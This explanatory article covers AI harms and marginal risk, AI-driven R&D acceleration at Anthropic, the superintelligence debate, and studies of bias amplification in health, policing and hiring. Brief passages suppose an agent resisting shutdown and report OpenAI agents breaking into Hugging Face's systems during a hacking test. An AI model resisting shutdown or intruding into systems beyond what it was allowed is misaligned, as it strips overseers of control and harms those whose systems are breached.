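# Superintelligence and the harms AI already does: bias, misinformation, job loss and what stronger systems could add

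## Background: present systems, superintelligence and the idea of a baseline

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the term into wide use. A chess engine that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can do nothing else, and neither would a machine that only matched competent professionals in every field. The definition leaves open how a superintelligence would work, whether it would have experiences and what its goals would be.

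Nobody has shown that such a system exists. Today's AI is more limited, and a company that hires staff may well use several kinds. A narrow AI does one kind of task, such as scoring job applications. A language model learns from large amounts of text and can write and answer questions, so the company might use one to draft letters to applicants. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code runner. It could search for candidates, read their public profiles, write to them and schedule interviews.

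These systems already do harm. Bias is a systematic error in judgement, especially one that disadvantages a group of people. For example, a scoring program trained on a firm's old hiring decisions marks women down because the firm's managers used to do so. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A lawyer asks a language model for precedents, the model produces a ruling that no court issued, and the lawyer cites it in a brief. Labour displacement occurs when people lose work because machines take over their tasks, as when a publisher stops commissioning translators and pays one editor to correct machine translations.

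### Risk and the baseline

A risk has a probability, which is how likely the harm is, and a severity, which is how bad it would be. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. A 10% chance of losing $100 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000 both have an expected loss of $10, although most people would not feel the same about them.

To judge what an AI system contributes to a risk, one needs a baseline, the level of harm that exists without that system. The marginal risk is the difference in probability:

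marginal risk = P(harm with the system) − P(harm without the system)

Suppose that a hospital has a 4% chance each year of a cyberattack that shuts it down, and that a new AI model raises the chance to 5%. The marginal risk is the difference, one percentage point. Of the five attacks expected in every hundred hospital-years, four would have happened without the model. If a shutdown costs $20 million, the model adds an expected loss of $200,000 a year. The marginal risk can also be negative. If the hospital's technicians use the model to find and close security holes, the chance may fall to 3%, which is a marginal risk of minus one point.

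The formula covers only probability, but a stronger system might leave the chance of an attack at 4% while making each shutdown last twice as long. A full comparison therefore multiplies probability by severity, once with the system and once without it, and compares the results. This comparison matters most for harms with a baseline of zero. A new kind of accident with a yearly chance of only 0.1% and a cost of $10 billion has an expected cost of $10 million a year, fifty times what the model added in the hospital example.

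The measured increase in risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose the hospital's risk was 3% before any AI, 4% with today's models, 5% with the next generation and 6% with the one after. A developer who compares each model with its predecessor finds an increase of one percentage point each time and can truthfully call it small, even though the risk has doubled since before AI. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, could in principle build up through such small steps or come from a single abrupt event.

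### What greater capability can do to a harm

A more capable system can reduce a harm, increase it or create one that present systems don't cause. A language model that looks up court rulings before it cites them will invent fewer of them. A model that writes more persuasively will convince more people of a deliberate lie. An agent that makes plans, holds passwords and pursues a goal its developers did not intend might be able to resist being switched off, which a program that scores job applications cannot do.

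A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but users may also check it less, so more errors can get through. For example, if a model makes ten errors in a hundred answers and a wary user catches nine, one gets through. If its successor makes only two, but the user has learned to trust it and stops checking, both get through.

We can't infer from the bias in today's AI whether superintelligence will be more or less biased, because that depends on the data and on the goal its developers give it. In the hiring example, suppose the firm's managers used to hire 30% of applicants with an unbroken work history and 15% of those with a career gap, many of them mothers, although both groups did the job equally well once hired. A crude program that learns to imitate the managers might treat a gap as an even worse sign than they did and select only 10% of the applicants who have one. A more capable program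 with the same goal would imitate the managers better and select 15%, which is less skewed than the crude program but as unfair as the managers. If the capable program's goal were instead to predict who will do the job well, and it had good records of performance, it would give the gap no weight, because the gap doesn't predict performance.

### How far AI had come by late 2026

How soon people need to ask these questions about superintelligence depends partly on how much AI research AI can do. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the concern as a loop in which a company hands coding and experiments to its model, the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, and each round leaves people less time to check that the new model is safe.

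AI systems have gained some of the component skills quickly. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Such jumps are one reason it is hard to forecast what the next system will be able to do.

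In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy, as Mint explained in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" this work. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy the solution alone. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

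Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. The company conceded that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk, as Business Today noted in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A share of work also does not translate directly into speed. If 26% of a project's working time were eliminated and the rest stayed the same, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The true figure could be higher because AI also speeds up some of the remaining work, or lower because people still supervise the part it leads.

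Anthropic tracks the speed of progress separately. Its safety policy sets a warning threshold, which is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. In its August 2026 risk report, the company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two, below the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and explicitly not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner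 considers the two statements compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. He notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Between the August report and the November filing, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal records and staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, which had grown since October 2025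 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but called that number very uncertain.

In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

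These numbers are uncertain. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the estimate, may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal pace look like acceleration. The benchmark index may also exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. But the estimate could prove too low for the months ahead if Anthropic automates more of its research. The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that the company had not yet released. Employees who used the best internal model guessed in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a gain in one person's productivity need not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

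The larger problem is that few people can check any of it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to verify. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's study also covers only one company.

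A result in mathematics is much easier to check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

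Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes two views of what the proof implies for AI in general. The safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky took it as the warning sign that people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI. The other possibility is that the skill behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematicians are also working through a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI. If that draft is correct, people could prove the theorem without Claude, and the baseline for this achievement is higher than the headlines suggested.

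### The dispute over whether superintelligence is near

Later in November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned that "superintelligence is arriving". He argued that models are already intelligent enough to greatly surpass people in every field, but still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and urged the industry not to accept a "handover" of society to AI, as TheWrap reported in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Wang runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, so he knows the technology well but also has a stake in how powerful people believe it to be. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with the warning but complained that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down.

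The computer scientist Cal Newport holds nearly the opposite view. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that no one knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether it is possible, and that if it is possible, it would still require many technical innovations. He thinks making language models larger will not be enough, and that the claim that the models will find the missing ideas themselves repeats a 1960s speculation without engaging with the technical details. Newport wrote in September, before METR's assessment and the Riemann proof, but others have since held the same view. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to the November debate by denying that there is any risk of superintelligence coming, and she sees the danger in the people who control the technology, Common Dreams reported.

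The two camps disagree mainly about how far success on well-specified tasks extends to other work. METR's benchmark index and the Lean proof both involve work that is easy to mark right or wrong. Wang expects AI to speed up work in the remaining fields soon, because they mainly need practical knowledge and access to experiments. If Newport is correct, faster progress of the present kind will produce better language models but never superintelligence. The evidence up to November 2026 fits either view, and expert forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive differ by decades.

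Newport still thinks the laboratories can cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Newport blames the incident on a reckless experiment by people who believed they were racing towards superintelligence, and he expects more "cyber mayhem" if the laboratories carry on as they are.

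## How automated systems amplify bias

A program that learns from biased data sometimes produces output that is even more biased, which researchers call bias amplification. This can happen unintentionally. A developer may train the program to predict the wrong thing, or the program may treat a slight tendency in unreliable data as a firm rule. Its decisions may also determine which data it learns from next, and the people who use it may pick up its errors and pass them on. A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs shape the data or the people that later shape the system.

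### Predicting the wrong thing

American health systems offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors decided whether to enrol those above the 55th.

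At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The reason was the label, the quantity a program learns to predict. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost. The developer had plausible grounds for using cost, since sicker people cost more on average and insurers have good records of costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They point to earlier research on the likely causes, which include poor access to transport, jobs and childcare that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

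Whether the software counts as biased depends on the outcome one checks. A score R is calibrated across races for an outcome Y if patients with the same score have the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have roughly the same health care costs. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But the two groups were not equally ill at any level of risk. A developer who tested only the product's cost predictions, which it was trained to make, would have found almost nothing wrong.

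Better prediction doesn't fix this problem and can make it worse. Two patients might have the same illnesses but different costs next year: $10,000 for the first and $8,200 for the second, who has trouble getting to a clinic. A crude program that uses only their diagnoses gives both the same score. A better program also uses their past bills, correctly predicts the difference, and ranks the second patient lower although she is just as ill.

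Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training several new programs on the same patients with the same method, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The cost program was the best at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, against 12.1% for the chronic-conditions program, so anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy on cost would have picked the more skewed one.

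The researchers also simulated a world without the disparity by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is much higher than 26.7% partly because the simulation used data on patients' actual health, which no program has in advance.

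The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers then worked with the company on a new label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the software unchanged, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. It took outside researchers with access to medical records to notice the gap between the goal the developers set and the result they wanted. The same kind of gap underlies many of the worries about far more powerful systems.

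### Turning a slight tilt into a rule

Even with the right target, a program can amplify bias if its data are unreliable. Many classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, are trained to make as few errors as possible. Suppose a classifier must label faces "sad" or "happy", people labeled 53% of the training examples sad, and the pictures are too blurred to give any clue. If the classifier answers "sad" at random 53% of the time, it will agree with people in 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of cases. If it always answers "sad", it will agree in 53%. It therefore makes the fewest errors by always answering "sad", which turns a 53/47 split in the labels into a 100/0 split in the output.

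Clear pictures prevent this amplification. The best rule is to answer "sad" whenever the probability of that label, given the picture, is above one half. For a plainly happy face, the probability is far below one half even if people lean slightly towards "sad". The lean determines the answer only when the picture gives little information, but in those cases the answer is nearly always "sad".

Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated the effect with real judgements in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people gave that answer 53.08% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network, a type of program often used to recognise images, on these 5,000 judgements. It classified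 65.33% of 300 new groups as more sad.

To test whether noise in the labels was responsible, the researchers trained the same network on other versions of the labels. The table gives bias as how far the share of "more sad" answers exceeded the correct 50%.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Accuracy of the network | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
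| Correct | 100% | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Correct, with 3% switched | 97% | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| Human judgements | 63% | 3% | 66% | 15% |
| Random, with a slight tilt | 50% | 3% | 50% | 50% |

A network trained on otherwise accurate labels with a 3% bias toward "sad" developed a 3% bias itself. The same bias in human labels produced a 15% bias in the network, and in random labels it produced a 50% bias, so the network called every group sad. The network trained on human labels was about as accurate as the people who made them but five times as biased. Because overall accuracy can hide this kind of amplification, audits of hiring models compare how the models treat different groups of applicants.

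A more capable classifier can reduce amplification by getting more information out of each picture, but it can't make the people who supplied the labels agree. If 52 out of 100 people would call a particular group of faces sad, a classifier that perfectly predicts the most common answer will label those faces sad every time. The program could preserve the uncertainty by reporting a 52% probability instead. But someone who has to invite or reject an applicant must still choose a cutoff, and if everyone chooses 50%, the amplification returns.

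### Collecting data only where the program looks

Some systems keep learning from data that their own decisions produce, unlike the health software and the face classifier, which learned from records that already existed. Predictive policing software, for example, directs patrols based on past crime records. Officers record the crimes they find, and these discovered incidents go back into the software, so a neighbourhood without patrols adds none, however much crime it has.

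Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this process with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. A city has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day follows the same steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour, and put the ball back.
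2. If the officer finds a crime there, add one more ball of the same colour.

Let the urn hold a red and b black balls, and let an officer who visits find a crime with probability p in A and q in B. The chances of adding a ball on a given day are

P(new red ball) = a/(a + b) × p

P(new black ball) = b/(a + b) × q

The software adds new crime records for two areas in the ratio ap to bq, where a and b are the numbers of existing records and p and q are the true crime rates. It therefore counts the existing records again each time it collects new ones. To learn the true rates, it would need to add records in the ratio p to q.

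Suppose that the urn starts with three red balls and two black ones, and that an officer finds a crime on half of all visits to either neighbourhood. The first four days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of a visit to A | Officer goes to | Finds a crime | Red and black balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | yes | 4 and 2 |
| 2 | 67% | A | no | 4 and 2 |
| 3 | 67% | A | yes | 5 and 2 |
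| 4 | 71% | B | yes | 5 and 3 |

On the fifth day the chance of a visit to A is 62.5%. It could also have fallen, and on average it stays at the initial 60%. Nothing moves it towards 50%, the correct share for two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate.

When the rates are equal, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution with average a/(a + b), where a and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Its density at a share x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1). With one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, the share settles within five percentage points of 60% about two times in three. If police recorded more crime in A only because they used to patrol it more, the software will tend to preserve that difference indefinitely.

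The result is more extreme when the rates differ. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, so that B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, B receives 52.4% of the new ones, which is correct. But once B holds 52.4% of the balls, it receives 54.8% of the new ones, and once it holds 90%, it receives 90.8%. B's share of the new balls always exceeds its share of the old ones, so its share cannot settle below 100%. Ensign and colleagues proved that it converges to 100% with probability one.

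That theorem describes the very long run. With rates as close as 10% and 11%, and 50 balls of each colour at the start, the urn would typically have to grow by a factor of billions before B's share reached 90%. The share grows faster when the rates differ more. It also grows faster when the system has a limited memory, because each new record then makes up a larger part of the total.

The researchers simulated a more realistic case with data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had compiled for an earlier study of the policing software PredPol. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug crime, which started with 609 and 379 balls in the urn, and removed 1% of the balls each day. Estimates of drug use based on public health data implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation its share rose to 100%. The researchers then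 compared the first area with a third, chosen at random, which had only 7 recorded incidents although its estimated drug use was nearly two-thirds of the first area's. The first area should have received 61% of the patrols in this comparison, but it again ended up with all of them.

Residents also report crimes, and their calls don't depend on where the officer is. Adding these reports to the model greatly reduces the error. With equal weight on reported and discovered incidents, the researchers' formula gives the busiest Oakland area about 60% of the patrols in the first comparison, close to the correct 56.7%. This result assumes that residents' reports match the true crime rate in every area, but the researchers acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't.

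The proposed correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents. When the officer finds a crime, the software draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. The chances become

P(new red ball) = a/(a + b) × p × b/(a + b)

P(new black ball) = b/(a + b) × q × a/(a + b)

Both now contain the same factor, ab/(a + b)², so the ratio between them is p to q. Suppose A gets 90% of the patrols and visits to either neighbourhood turn up a crime 10% of the time. In a hundred days the officer finds an average of nine crimes in A and one in B. The software discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, leaving an average of 0.9 records for each.

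The method doesn't require access to the inner workings of the policing software, because it only filters the records that go in. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a simulation of PredPol, using 300 one-year runs. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the correct rates. With it, they fluctuated noisily around the correct rates. The correction may fail if officers discover crime more readily in some places than in others, for instance because they stop more people there. It also assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime. Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that more accurate policing software would leave many ethical concerns about the criminal justice system unaddressed.

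The same loop can arise wherever a decision determines what the decision-maker finds out. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid a loan, and an employer doesn't learn how well rejected applicants would have worked. Making a system more capable doesn't by itself supply the missing information. A system that detected the gap could recommend some random patrols or a few loans to people it would normally refuse, but only if its developers made learning part of its goal and accepted the cost of the experiments.

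### What people learn from biased AI

A feedback loop can also include the people who use a system. In the next stage of their experiment, Glickman and Sharot recruited 50 new participants, who first judged the faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For another 300 groups of faces, they gave an answer, saw the biased network's answer and could then change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 32.7% of the time.

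Their initial answers, given before they saw the network's answers for the same faces, also changed. The share of "more sad" answers rose to 56.3% during the interaction and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. The participants therefore not only deferred to the network on individual cases but also began to classify new faces as it did.

The researchers repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. A second group studied the original participants' answers and then judged new faces. They called the faces more sad 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the original 53%. When a third group saw the second group's answers, its share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.6% to 51.5%, which could be due to chance. But the human advisers were much less biased than the network, so they had less bias to pass on.

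The researchers misled two more groups about where the answers came from, to separate the effect of the answers from that of their source. Participants who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person reached 55.3% in the last block. Those who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI reached 54.6%. Both the network's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI seem to have mattered. If people trust more capable systems more, any bias that remains in those systems could influence them more.

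The same willingness to learn from AI helps people when the AI is right. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and a biased one whose estimates were about 25 points too high. Participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, a small part of the algorithm's error. It reached 5.0 points in a follow-up with more rounds. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equal effects.

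Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for portraits of financial managers, 85% of the images showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers. Participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32.4% of the time before they saw the generated portraits and 38.2% afterwards. The choices of a control group that looked at abstract patterns didn't change significantly. Each set of portraits appeared for 1.5 seconds, about as long as people look at an image while scrolling on a phone.

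AI can also push people away from a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 participants, who looked at photographs of strangers and chose character traits that fitted their first impression. Earlier ratings showed how strongly people associate each trait with men or women. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the average ratings of the traits participants chose for men and for women. Participants judged 24 faces without help, then 24 more with advice they believed came from an AI.

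All groups started with some gender stereotyping. Advice that matched the stereotypes increased it, and advice that contradicted them reversed it, so that participants gave men more feminine traits and women more masculine ones. But the stereotypical advice was more persuasive. In the second experiment, participants took on 46% of its bias and 29% of the bias in the opposite advice. Most of the resistance was to giving men feminine traits, while participants readily accepted masculine traits for women.

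In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the advice as short descriptions. These made the counter-stereotypical advice more persuasive than the traits alone had, but had little effect on how persuasive the stereotypical advice was. Neutral descriptions removed the participants' bias when the researchers told the model to use the chosen traits word for word, but the bias persisted when the model could phrase the descriptions freely.

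Allan and colleagues see the reversal as encouraging for efforts to remove bias. Yet participants who gave men feminine traits were still judging strangers by sex. The task also had no correct answers, so, unlike the experiment with moving dots, it can't show whether anyone's judgement improved.

Both research teams chose the biased advice that participants saw, so their results don't show how often deployed systems are biased. The tasks had no serious consequences, and participants never found out whether they had been right. A recruiter who uses the same software for years might absorb more of its bias than the participants did, or might learn from new employees' performance that it is wrong. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effect lasts. They also tested only one turn of the loop, from people to a network and on to other people, and didn't train a second network on the altered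 judgements. Researchers could settle these questions by giving some professionals a biased system and comparing their decisions with a control group's, but Allan and colleagues rule that out as unethical when the decisions affect people's lives. They also note that companies have reasons to keep quiet about their own failures.

In real decisions about who entered the health programme, doctors corrected little of the software's bias, although they could use their own judgement and had access to information from patients' medical records. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, the share would have been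 26.9%. It is unclear from the data whether the scores influenced the doctors or the doctors would have made similar choices without the software.

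## Whether more capable models are less biased

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, which contains many prejudices. Developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. If a new model is less biased than an old one, the reason may be greater capability, different post-training or both.

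### Identical applicants with different names

Economists measure discrimination in hiring by sending employers made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In Boston and Chicago, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used fourteen language models in place of employers.

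They took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one candidate at a time, with an instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. After the researchers excluded incomplete records, 24,024 pairs remained for each model. They defined the race gap, in percentage points, as

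race gap = [P(yes | White) − P(yes | Black)] × 100

Only pairs in which the model answered differently for the two candidates affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names over White names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are weak enough to be chance findings among so many tests. The researchers also compared men with women in 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women, and two showed no significant gap.

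The table shows eight of the models. Positive gaps favour White or male candidates, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not significantly different from zero. The last column, calculated from the researchers' counts, gives the share of Black–White pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

| Model | Year | Race gap | Gender gap | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
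| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | −0.16* | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

The larger of the two Llama models has much smaller gaps, which suggests that capability helps. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, and Qwen3.5, which is far larger than either Llama model, still has a gap of about one point. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training first overcorrected the bias in the training text and later came closer to neutrality. Unlike better imitation of human employers, that would explain why the gap changed direction. However,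 they didn't compare any model before and after post-training, and they had only one model from 2023. They also tested mostly the smaller, cheaper models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A model with a gap of zero can still be influenced by names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. It accepted only the White candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black candidate in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. Some of these differences may be random variation in the computation, but one applicant's gain doesn't help another who misses an interview because of her name.

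The significance of a gap also depends on how many candidates a model accepts overall. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so a gap of 2.12 points means it rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often than White ones. If an employer interviewed only one applicant in twenty, a two-point gap would make a large relative difference to an applicant's chance of an interview.

### What a yes-or-no test can miss

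Gao and colleagues used a single prompt, required a one-word answer and switched off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Employers may instead ask for scores or rankings, which can reveal differences that a yes-or-no answer hides. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100 but still shortlisted the résumé every time. If it had lowered a candidate's score by 12 points because of her name, a yes-or-no audit of that job would not have detected the bias.

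Roy and colleagues also tested the effect of names by having four models score résumés for 14 jobs in India. They varied whether the surname was associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, historically disadvantaged groups that India's constitution protects. They found no significant overall effect, but some individual scores differed widely. After they removed two qualifications from a surgeon's résumé, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave "Rahul Damor" 30 points and "Rahul Tiwari" 70, although both names had scored 72 with the full résumé. Damor is a surname associated with the protected groups, but in other cases the surname associated with those groups scored higher. The researchers selected these examples after seeing the results, so the examples are evidence of erratic scoring more than of caste prejudice.

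The bias an audit finds also depends on what it asks the model. For *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whether they would hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what salary they would offer. Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely to get the job than men with the same résumé, yet most models offered them less money. An audit that asked only about hiring would have missed the bias against women in pay. Instructing the models to evaluate everyone fairly did not consistently reduce these biases.

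Names are also an unusually obvious signal of race, and developers know that auditors use them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used a subtler signal, dialect, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked for judgements about the writers without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes in hypothetical trials. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models' answers were much more positive. Greater size and training on human feedback had improved what the models said openly about race but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

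Those models are now old, but related biases have turned up since. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that models associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made less favourable decisions about them. Unlike in the American study, the bias was stronger when the prompt explicitly labelled someone a dialect speaker. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race but not about German dialects. If so, we can infer little about untested biases from improvement on a well-known one.

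### The case against Workday

Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so it is hard to find out how much such biases matter in real hiring. The most important lawsuit on the subject concerns Workday, a California company that supplies personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, who sued in 2023, says he applied for over 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer turned him down. One of the disputed features compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match from "strong" to "low".

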